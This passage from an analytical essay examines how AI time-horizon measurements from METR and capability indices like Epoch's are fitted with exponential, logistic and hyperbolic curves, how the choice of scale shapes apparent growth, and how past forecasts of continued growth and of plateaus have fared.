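where σ is again the logistic function eˣ/(1 + eˣ). When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones. This S-curve describes one system's success on tasks of different lengths. It isn't a model of growth over time, and it puts no ceiling on h.

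Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of h for 12 leading systems against their release dates and fitted a straight line, which amounts to fitting an exponential to h. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had about 110 minutes. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Any single system's horizon is much less certain than the doubling time. But a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every system's horizon, so it affects the line's slope less than its level.

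The doubling time also depends on which years and tasks go into it, as these figures from the same paper show.

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| All tasks, 2019–2025, at 80% success | 204 days |
| Without the shortest tasks, 2023–2025 | 172 days |
| All tasks, systems from 2024 only | 143 days |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days |

SWE-bench Verified is a separate set of programming problems from open-source projects, and its task lengths are annotators' estimates. METR had people do four of the problems that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes. They took 33 minutes on average, while METR's calculation had assumed about four minutes. If easy problems take people longer than estimated, the calculated horizons of weak systems are too short, and growth looks too fast. Kwa and colleagues think this is at least part of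 the reason the doubling time was only 70 days.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. Using these, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, though METR had warned in the original paper that its figures for 2024 and 2025 rested on only seven systems.

For a long-range forecast, the doubling time matters far more than the starting level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an earlier OpenAI system with a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon reaches one month of work (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling the doubling time delays that date by another 4.8 years, while a true horizon for o1 of half the length delays it by only 0.6 years.

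In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues explain why METR chose an exponential. It fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They didn't rule out a logistic (S-shaped) curve. They wrote that the early part of a logistic looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They also thought that curves with more parameters would probably overfit, given only 12 systems.

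### A logistic curve with a smaller error

Ge and colleagues thought METR had dismissed the S-curve too quickly. They cite an earlier version of METR's paper, which they describe as placing a logistic's inflection point far in the future. They took METR's newer data on 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted

h = Lσ(ad + b)

where d is the release date, L is the ceiling, and a and b set the steepness and timing. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as METR's usually are, the logistic typically missed by about five minutes and the exponential by about 18.

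Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of h, while they fitted their curve by minimising errors in h, which the mean squared error also measures. A curve that is 25% too low misses by half a second for GPT-2 but by about 27 minutes for o3, which makes the squared error eleven million times as large. Squared errors in minutes therefore give the newest systems nearly all the weight and the first few years almost none.

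The logistic also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has only two. An exponential is the limit of a logistic as the ceiling goes to infinity, so the best logistic can't do worse than the best exponential when both minimise the same errors. The logistic would therefore have had the smaller error even if there were no ceiling. Finally, all the errors are in-sample, because Ge and colleagues tested the curves on the same systems they used to fit them.

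### The same mismatch in favour of a hyperbola

A few months earlier, someone had used a similarly mismatched comparison to argue for the opposite conclusion. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a forecaster fitted METR's horizons with a hyperbola,

h = A/(t₁ − t)^q

which reaches infinity at the date t₁. The fit put that date in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. With q = 2, the total error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential. The forecaster concluded that AI progress might be faster than exponential and that an infinite time horizon could be very near.

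Because the forecaster had published the code, a reader could find the problem. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared errors in the horizons. When the reader fitted both to the horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When the reader fitted both to the logarithms, the hyperbola did much worse. The forecaster agreed and corrected the post. The forecast date for q = 1 was also wrong, because METR was still measuring finite horizons in 2026.

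An exponential can legitimately be fitted to logarithms, if proportional errors matter most, or to raw values, if errors in hours do. But the reader's exponential, fitted to raw values, doubled about every 4.5 months, whereas METR's doubled about every seven. So a forecaster who has already settled on an exponential can shorten its doubling time by about a third by measuring errors differently.

The reader didn't treat the corrected result as proof of an exponential. A curve that grows faster than any exponential looked almost identical to the exponential, and an S-curve fitted slightly better with the help of two more adjustable numbers. The forecasts from these two alternative curves went in opposite directions.

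### Base ability and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the single logistic. They also proposed a reason for a plateau, which was that two technologies had driven progress and that one of them was already running out. In their model, the horizon of a system released on date d is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is base ability, which comes from the amount of data, the size of the model and ordinary training. The ability that reasoning training adds is r, and the term with r is zero for systems without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Both b and r follow logistic curves, so this is a small example of the stack of S-curves described earlier.

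The fit put the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection point of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and growth in reasoning ability then hid the slowdown. Reasoning ability would also soon level off unless there was another breakthrough.

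Ge and colleagues also fitted versions in which b and r are exponentials or flexible curves called splines. The mean squared error in the horizons was 204 for the logistic version, 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials. These errors are not strong support for the plateau, because Ge and colleagues fitted these versions to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. This is also why the exponential version did so badly. If γ₂ is close to zero, that version is practically the same as METR's curve, so it should be able to match METR's error of 340, but its error was eight times as large.

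Ge and colleagues presented all this as an alternative, not a forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. They also said that only knowledge of the field, not the curve, could show whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning was coming.

### The implied ceiling and what came next

The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, L, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's paper put o3, released seven weeks before 6 June 2025, at about 110 minutes. If the curve was at about that level on 6 June, its ceiling is about 220 minutes (3 hours 40 minutes). With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 systems, no system can be more than about 20 minutes from the curve, so a ceiling between three and five hours is a reasonable guess.

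This ceiling was in doubt before the preprint appeared. In a January note from METR (2026), a researcher wrote that they had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That system was not among the 15. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the preprint, and METR put its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR said only that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

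METR's original exponential also did badly. The table starts from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes and projects it forward at each of three METR doubling times, over the roughly 295 days to the release of Opus 4.6.

| Curve | Horizon in early February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic with the implied ceiling | under 3 h 40 min |
| Doubling every 207 days | 4 h 55 min |
| Doubling every 143 days | 7 h 40 min |
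| Doubling every 89 days | 18 h 15 min |
| METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min |

The increase from o3 to Opus 4.6 corresponds to a doubling time of about 109 days. A METR staff member wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that forecasts for software engineering from mid-January already felt "much too conservative" a month later. Anyone who had extended the 2019–2025 trend would have been wrong by a factor of 2.4, in the same direction as Ge and colleagues.

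One reason to be careful with these later measurements is that they come from different tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the newer set has 157 tasks from the collection that supplied most of the original set's longer tasks, five research engineering problems, and 66 very short tasks, the same number as before. Ge and colleagues might have found a somewhat higher ceiling if they had used horizons from this set throughout.

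METR also had to correct its results because its fitting method had penalized large values of β, which made every system's success curve slightly too shallow. A strong system succeeds at most tasks and fails mainly at the longest, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported in March that the penalty had therefore tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong systems and shorten those of weak ones. Removing it reduced the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

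The most serious problem is the shortage of long tasks. Outside the very short group, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts only 96 tasks whose length comes from a person's successful attempt. The other 66 have only a researcher's estimate, and they probably include many of the longest tasks, since people are less likely to finish those. In its January note, METR put the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest systems, because they can do most of the tasks. A system that completes nearly everything in the set could have a horizon of 16 hours or 60. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend, leaves out every system with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, in line with METR's own fitting rule.

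The fitted ceiling is too low even with these caveats. Half of 11 hours 59 minutes is about six hours, which is still more than a generous estimate of L. A logistic that had its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and went on to reach 12 hours would have had to be at six hours on that date, more than three times o3's horizon. METR's correction and the change of tasks are both far too small to account for that difference.

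The measurements do not rule out a ceiling. If it were 100 hours, the percentage growth rate would have fallen by only about 12% when the horizon reached 12 hours, too little to detect when horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. Ge and colleagues' explanation of the plateau could also be right with later dates. Their two-part model was close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so both were well below the horizon measured in February, but a third technology or a longer period of growth in reasoning would explain their model's shortfall. They were right that forecasts from these data, including their own, are fragile.

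The fitted inflection point also fell close to the present, five and a half months before the newest system in the data. This often happens when growth is unfinished.

### What the data can still distinguish

Better statistics don't remove the ambiguity. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's task results and found that four growth curves, one of which levels off, fitted equally well. Their forecasts differed considerably, even between two curves that don't level off. The 95% range for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 for the curve that is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic one.

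One reply was that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier systems. The best fit over the whole period would probably be a straight line or one that bends slightly upwards. This is a reasonable objection, and it narrows the choice of shapes for the past. But a curve that follows a straight line for seven years can still bend up or down in the eighth. METR thinks the argument from infinity, which the AI 2027 modellers also used, is a good reason to expect an upward bend eventually, but says there is little data on how sharp it would be.

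A more basic question is whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling in the length of a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, f, which they estimated from the data. In the simpler of their two models, the chance p that a system completes a task of length t is given by

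ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the system, and β and f are the same for all systems. If f were a straight line, this would be a version of METR's model.

The curve relating the time a task takes a person to its difficulty for AI is nearly straight, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

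Their second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it allows for similarities between related tasks. It treats repeated attempts as partly redundant. If attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data they did in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks, which is another reason the small number of long tasks matters so much.

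To test whether the flexible curve was overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both models beat the straight-line version on all 12. For most individual systems the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems.

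The largest changes were for systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% ranges. METR's original paper put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at nine minutes and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 29 minutes. The horizon had tripled in five months, but almost all of the increase was within the flat stretch, so the newer system may have been only modestly more able. For the strongest systems, the old and new models give nearly the same horizons. The reanalysis therefore gives no reason to think that Opus 4.6 was below Ge and colleagues' ceiling.

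It also doesn't cast doubt on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth, which comes from the data and not from their models, since the models don't use release dates. After rescaling, the abilities, α, from their second model matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than that model's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of steadily rising ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

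The flat stretch does make it harder to recognise a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than the present ones could include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. On a steep stretch, AI ability could rise at the same pace as before while the time horizon barely moved, and the chart would look like the top of an S-curve. The horizon would rise quickly on a flat stretch, even without a breakthrough. Comparing each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people would show which was happening, but someone would first have to build the longer tasks and pay people to do them. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

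## How the choice of scale changes the shape

Nguyen and Fithian accepted METR's trend but questioned the labels on its vertical axis. Different labels can change the curve's shape as well as its units, because a quantity that grows exponentially on one scale may grow linearly, or flatten out, on another.

Suppose the ability of the best AI system, a, starts at zero and rises by one unit a year. One observer reports a. Another reports the length of task the system can do, 2ᵃ minutes. A third gives each year's system a test centred on an ability of 5 and reports the pass rate, σ(a − 5), where σ is the same logistic function as before.

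| Year | Ability | Length of task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 minutes | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 minutes | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 minutes | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 64 minutes | 73% |
| 8 | 8 | 256 minutes | 95.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 minutes | 99.3% |

The first observer draws a straight line, the second an exponential and the third an S-curve. In the tenth year, task length grows by 512 minutes, more than in the previous nine years combined, while the pass rate rises by only 1.1 percentage points. Someone who saw only the third chart might think that progress had almost stopped. The S-curve's inflection point depends on the test, and would come in year eight instead of year five if the test were centred on 8.

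The conversion also works in reverse. If p is the pass rate, the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), grow 2.7-fold every year without limit. The same is true of any logistic curve, so for the earlier quantity with a ceiling of 1,000, the ratio y/(1,000 − y) doubles every year. Relabelling the vertical axis can turn any steadily rising curve into any other, so a claim about shape means little without a justification for the scale.

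### Three types of scale

How far a scale can be relabelled depends on what its numbers mean.

| Scale | Permitted relabelling | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Finishing places in a race | Which of two things is higher |
| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Degrees Celsius | Also whether growth is speeding up |
| Ratio | A new unit only | Kelvins, minutes, people | Also how many times larger one thing is |

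A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius, but it is a 36% increase in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and a 3.5% increase in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Only the kelvin figure describes the temperature itself. Similarly, "ten times better" has a meaning only if zero on the scale stands for no ability and equal steps stand for equal amounts of ability.

Exponential growth is only meaningful on a ratio scale, because it is defined by the size of the increase relative to the current level. Adding 100 to each term of the series 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 101, 102, 104, 108, which grows by about 1%, then 2%, then 4%. The gains between terms are unchanged, so an interval scale can show a straight line or an inflection point, but not a constant doubling time. An ordinal scale only ranks values, so none of these shapes is meaningful on it.

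In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. Lewis separates two steps, from a score to the thing it measures and from that thing to what people care about. A footballer's sprint time is on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer. A loose connection is enough to say that one system is probably better than another, but both steps have to be almost exact to say how much better.

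He finds Elo ratings, which chess players use, the most respectable scale in their own terms. If two players have ratings A and B, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning at any level. The rating A has no true zero, but 10^(A/400) does, and doubling it doubles the player's odds against every opponent. A chess program that gains 120 points a year therefore improves linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by odds. Outside games, odds are a less convincing measure of ability. A system that outscores another on 99.9% of coding problems has odds of about 1,000 to one, but Lewis doubts that anyone would call it a thousand times better at coding.

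### Tests that end at 100%

Most AI benchmarks report the share of questions a system answers correctly. A share can't exceed 100%, so a system that keeps improving will trace something like an S-curve on any such test, whether or not its ability has a ceiling. The questions determine when the curve bends. *Scaling I* (2025), a teaching module on educational measurement, calls this dependence on the questions a serious limitation of raw scores.

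Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives scores on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), a mock version of the American AIME competition, and FrontierMath (problems that are hard even for specialists). The second column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| System | Index | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 112 | 54% | – | – |
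| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored near the top of one test and near the bottom of another. From June 2024 to January 2025, the best score in the table rose by 70 points on the mock AIME and 10 on FrontierMath. Over the next seven months, it rose by 14 points on the mock AIME and 16 on FrontierMath. For the same systems over the same period, progress in mathematics slowed sharply as measured by the mock AIME and sped up as measured by FrontierMath.

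A test designer can delay the bend by including questions of very different difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that when the number of questions is fixed, a wider range leaves fewer at each level, which makes the results noisier. No range is wide enough for every system. For example, the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

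To get past these limits, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale. They assumed that a system's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Systems that share a benchmark can be compared directly, and benchmarks that share systems link the rest. The result has no maximum.

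The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a constant and divide every α by it. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 46% higher. For the published index, Epoch AI set the two at 130 and 150, so GPT-5 is 15% higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on the choice of zero.

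Epoch AI claims that the scale is linear, so a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Lewis accepts that caveat but disputes that the scale is linear. The distances between systems come from the assumed function σ, which makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that it fitted almost as well.

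Lewis grants that swapping one function for another wouldn't change the broad picture much. He worries more about the assumption that the function has the same shape for every benchmark. Designers write new tests to separate the current systems, so the tests and the systems change together. If new tests separated systems more finely than old ones, scores could rise steadily even while progress slowed. The statistical model can correct for this only by assuming the shared shape, because without that assumption the data determine only the order of the systems.

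### One picture on two axes

The index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis thinks these are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to the two supports him:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The capability of the leading systems had been growing by about 0.55 units a year. Under the formula, this steady rise multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, which means it doubles about every four months.

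METR's raw scores show the same effect. According to a comment on *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, o3 completed 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The time horizon roughly tripled between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. A chart of the same attempts at the same tasks could therefore show either a gain of nine percentage points or a threefold increase.

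The post argued that METR's exponential followed almost automatically from the logistic curve that METR fits to each system's results. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves also gave an exponential trend. The employee thought the trend arose mainly because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate.

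Suppose a test has one task of each length: 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, up to 1,024. If a system solves one more task each year, from shortest to longest, its score rises by the same amount every year, while the length of task it can do doubles. If the lengths were 1, 2, 3, 4 minutes and so on, the same rise in score would add only one minute a year.

Another commenter found it "a bit circular" to take the logarithm of task length as the natural scale and then discover steady progress on it, but also observed that the trend still depends on when a new system solves the next task, which METR didn't choose. If METR added fifty tasks of about an hour, raw scores would jump when systems reached that length, but the date when systems could do hour-long tasks would stay the same. The exponential growth in minutes is therefore a finding, though an uncertain one, and whether minutes measure capability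 is a separate question.

Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder, so a steady gain in ability would show up as exponential growth in the number of minutes. In *How to game the METR plot*, a researcher on METR's side described much the same relationship. A task at one level of complexity often consists of several tasks from the level below, as a shopping trip consists of driving to the shop, buying food and driving home. If tasks at each level take three times as long as those at the level below, a system that climbs one level a year triples its time horizon every year.

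Lewis compares two of Anthropic's systems to show how odd it is to treat capability as proportional to minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. On that reading, the step between them would be larger than all AI progress before it.

Any exponential has this property. The last doubling of an epidemic infects more people than all the earlier ones together, and nobody finds that odd. The comparison therefore shows that people don't use the word "capability" for something proportional to minutes. That is enough for Lewis's argument, but it isn't an objection to exponential growth in minutes. He allows that intuition might be wrong, since eyes and ears also compress large differences in light and sound.

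### What an acceleration means

An analyst has to choose a scale before asking whether AI progress has accelerated. On a linear scale of hours, any exponential growth accelerates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting any curve. On this logarithmic scale, acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened, and an exponential curve is a double exponential in hours.

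Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well the curves predicted later systems, mainly over the following six months. The capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

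Lewis offers another explanation for the agreement between the first three measures. Around 2024, designers introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models and distinguish between them more finely. METR's task set has a similar change, where the very short tasks end and the longer ones begin, and its trend steepens at about that point. If Lewis is right, the measures share a flaw in how they were built, and their agreement adds little evidence of a real acceleration. He calls his case far from conclusive. Epoch AI is cautious for a different reason. Its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train systems on them.

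Switching to another smooth scale can't show whether a sudden speed-up comes from the scale or from reasoning training. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, the curve has a corner at that date on an ordinary chart, a logarithmic one or any other smooth scale. Only a scale with its own corner could create or hide it. Comparing slower developers could help distinguish the two explanations. If the scale is the cause, their curves should steepen when they reach the same level, even if that happens a year later. If reasoning training is the cause, each developer's curve should steepen when it adopts that training, whatever level it has reached.

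### Quantities that people can count

The number of people infected in an epidemic has a true zero and a fixed unit. Zero means that no one has caught the disease, and 200 people infected are twice as many as 100. The same is true of megawatts of electricity and numbers of computing operations. Whether such a quantity has a constant doubling time is therefore a question with a definite answer, even if poor records make it hard to find.

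Anyone describing the shape of growth has to say which quantity they mean. In an epidemic where people recover, the total number of cases follows an S-curve, but the number of people ill rises and then falls. Knowing how one quantity grows also doesn't tell us how another that depends on it will grow. For example, computing power can grow tenfold without making AI systems ten times as capable.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) distinguishes such natural units from what she calls squishy ones. If a system's score on FrontierMath's 300 problems rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more. The gain could come from a broad advance in mathematics or from one new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Her natural units include time horizons, the profits that AI agents make, and the time people save by using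 AI.

She and Lewis can both be right about time horizons, because minutes are a natural unit for the length of a task but a poor one for capability. The minutes also depend on whose time METR measures. If METR timed more skilled people who finished every task in half the time, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. If their speed advantage were larger on harder tasks, the doubling time would change too.

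The same thing happens when someone converts time horizons into economic value. A METR researcher guessed that doubling the time horizon might make work on much longer tasks only about 1.2 times as fast, because people would step in half as often but each problem would take longer to fix. If that ratio held for ten doublings, the time horizon would be about a thousand times as long and the work about six times as fast. Both would grow exponentially, but the speed of work would take almost four times as long to double.

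Lewis ends up preferring economic measures such as revenue and employment. They respond late to AI and change for many other reasons, but most people already know why a doubling of unemployment would matter.

### Dates

The choice of scale may not matter to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular job. In the first table, the system reaches an ability of 8, a task length of 256 minutes and a pass rate of 95.3% in the same year, and changing the scale doesn't change that year. Lizka similarly recommends using benchmarks to track whether a system can do a particular thing yet.

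This reply is correct about dates in the past. A forecast also needs a curve, and people tend to extend whatever looks simple on the scale in front of them. Suppose the three observers stop in year four, and each assumes that every later year will bring the same gain as the last one. The one who watches ability expects to reach the 256-minute level in year eight. The one who watches the pass rate, which has just risen by 15 points, expects it about seven months later. The one who watches minutes, which have just risen by eight, expects it in year 34.

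All three have applied the continuation rule. The last should have noticed that the yearly gain in minutes had been doubling, and anyone who fitted an exponential to the minutes would also get year eight. The data can therefore show which scale has given a straight line so far, but they are much less informative about whether the line will stay straight. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that the date of the first automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model can move from 2028 to 2050, depending on how sharply the trend in time horizons bends upwards.

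The date also has to correspond to the ability to do a real job. Forecasters often pick a threshold, such as a time horizon of one month, and extend the trend to reach it. Lewis doesn't object to the arithmetic, but the argument then depends mostly on the claim that something important happens at the threshold. METR's researcher raises a similar difficulty. A system with a three-year time horizon might be able to replace either a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no exchanges with a human, so they can't show which.

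*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to set better thresholds by placing groups of people on the same scales as AI systems. On its scale for fluid intelligence, AI passes the top human groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stays linear. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups slightly differently, which moved the dates by a few months to several years.

A threshold that is close for one kind of work may be far off for another. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If the shorter horizons also double every seven months, they are three to four years behind. On a logarithmic chart, the two trends would be parallel lines, and an employer whose staff work mainly on screen would need to use the lower one.

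## How predictions of continuation and of levelling-off have fared

People were predicting whether growth would continue or level off long before anyone charted AI progress, and many of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Astral Codex Ten keeps a mock hall of fame for forecasters who expected a plateau too soon, and critics of exponential charts can point to trends that stopped. Such examples help explain how forecasts go wrong, but estimating how often they do requires studies of many trends that weren't selected for how they ended.

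### Plateaus that came late or not at all

Alexander ranks the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons first and the *World Energy Outlook* second. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which Alexander mistakenly calls the World Energy Organization, publishes this report every year. In edition after edition, the IEA projected that solar panel installations would level off from the latest figure, but they kept growing. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The tenfold increase took seven years, at about 40% growth a year, instead of the projected 21 years at about 12%.

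The IEA says that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of any single edition, but a weaker one for a long series of editions that all missed in the same direction, because by then the agency could have treated new solar policies as part of the trend.

United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates are a third example. The UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. The decline must slow eventually, because a birth rate can't fall below zero, but the UN expected this too early. South Korea's rate, which was down to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, may now have stopped falling, but Alexander notes that Colombia's and Chile's have not.

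Forecasters of peak oil had better reasons for expecting growth to end. The Earth contains a finite amount of oil, production records are good, and output from individual regions often rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used such a curve to predict that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, and stayed below that level until the late 2010s, when shale oil pushed it higher. World production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later forecasts, not all based on fitted curves, that wrongly predicted an imminent world peak. Lists of failed S-curves tend to leave out Hubbert's American forecast, but a fair account of levelling-off should include it.

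Some predictions that COVID-19 would level off failed within months. Logistic curves had described the first Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect. In April 2020, a data scientist fitted one to American cases and reported on his blog that it matched the data very well at first but soon diverged from them. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020, which used more sophisticated methods, predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Confirmed cases passed that number before the end of July. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, the total was at least ten times as high.

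They attribute the errors partly to poor government and to second and third waves that the models left out. But most of the errors were also in the direction one would expect from S-curves fitted to unfinished growth, which tend to start slowing too early.

### Trends that stopped

The most spectacular failure on the other side reached its due date on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

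population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent r of about 2 in the equation y′ = kyʳ. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, and the formula gives infinity on the final day. The margin of error for that date was 5.5 years either way. The curve missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average, over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions.

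They also had a mechanism in mind. Populations of animals that compete for food grow more slowly as they get larger, which is the usual argument for a logistic curve. But humans can talk and cooperate, so more people might mean better technology, better living conditions and faster population growth per head. They concluded that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

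For decades the forecast held up well. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms reports that he found population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that the formula outperformed many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and dates the formula's failure to about 1993. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the curve with newer data, puts that failure around 2000. When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

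The break in the trend was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula required growth to speed up from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994. Actual growth was faster than 1.5% in the 1960s, which put population ahead of the forecast, but it peaked at a little over 2%. *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (UA.News, 2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates that peak to the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. Population's early lead over the forecast then took about thirty years to disappear, so anyone who compared only those two numbers would have thought the trend was holding long after it had broken.

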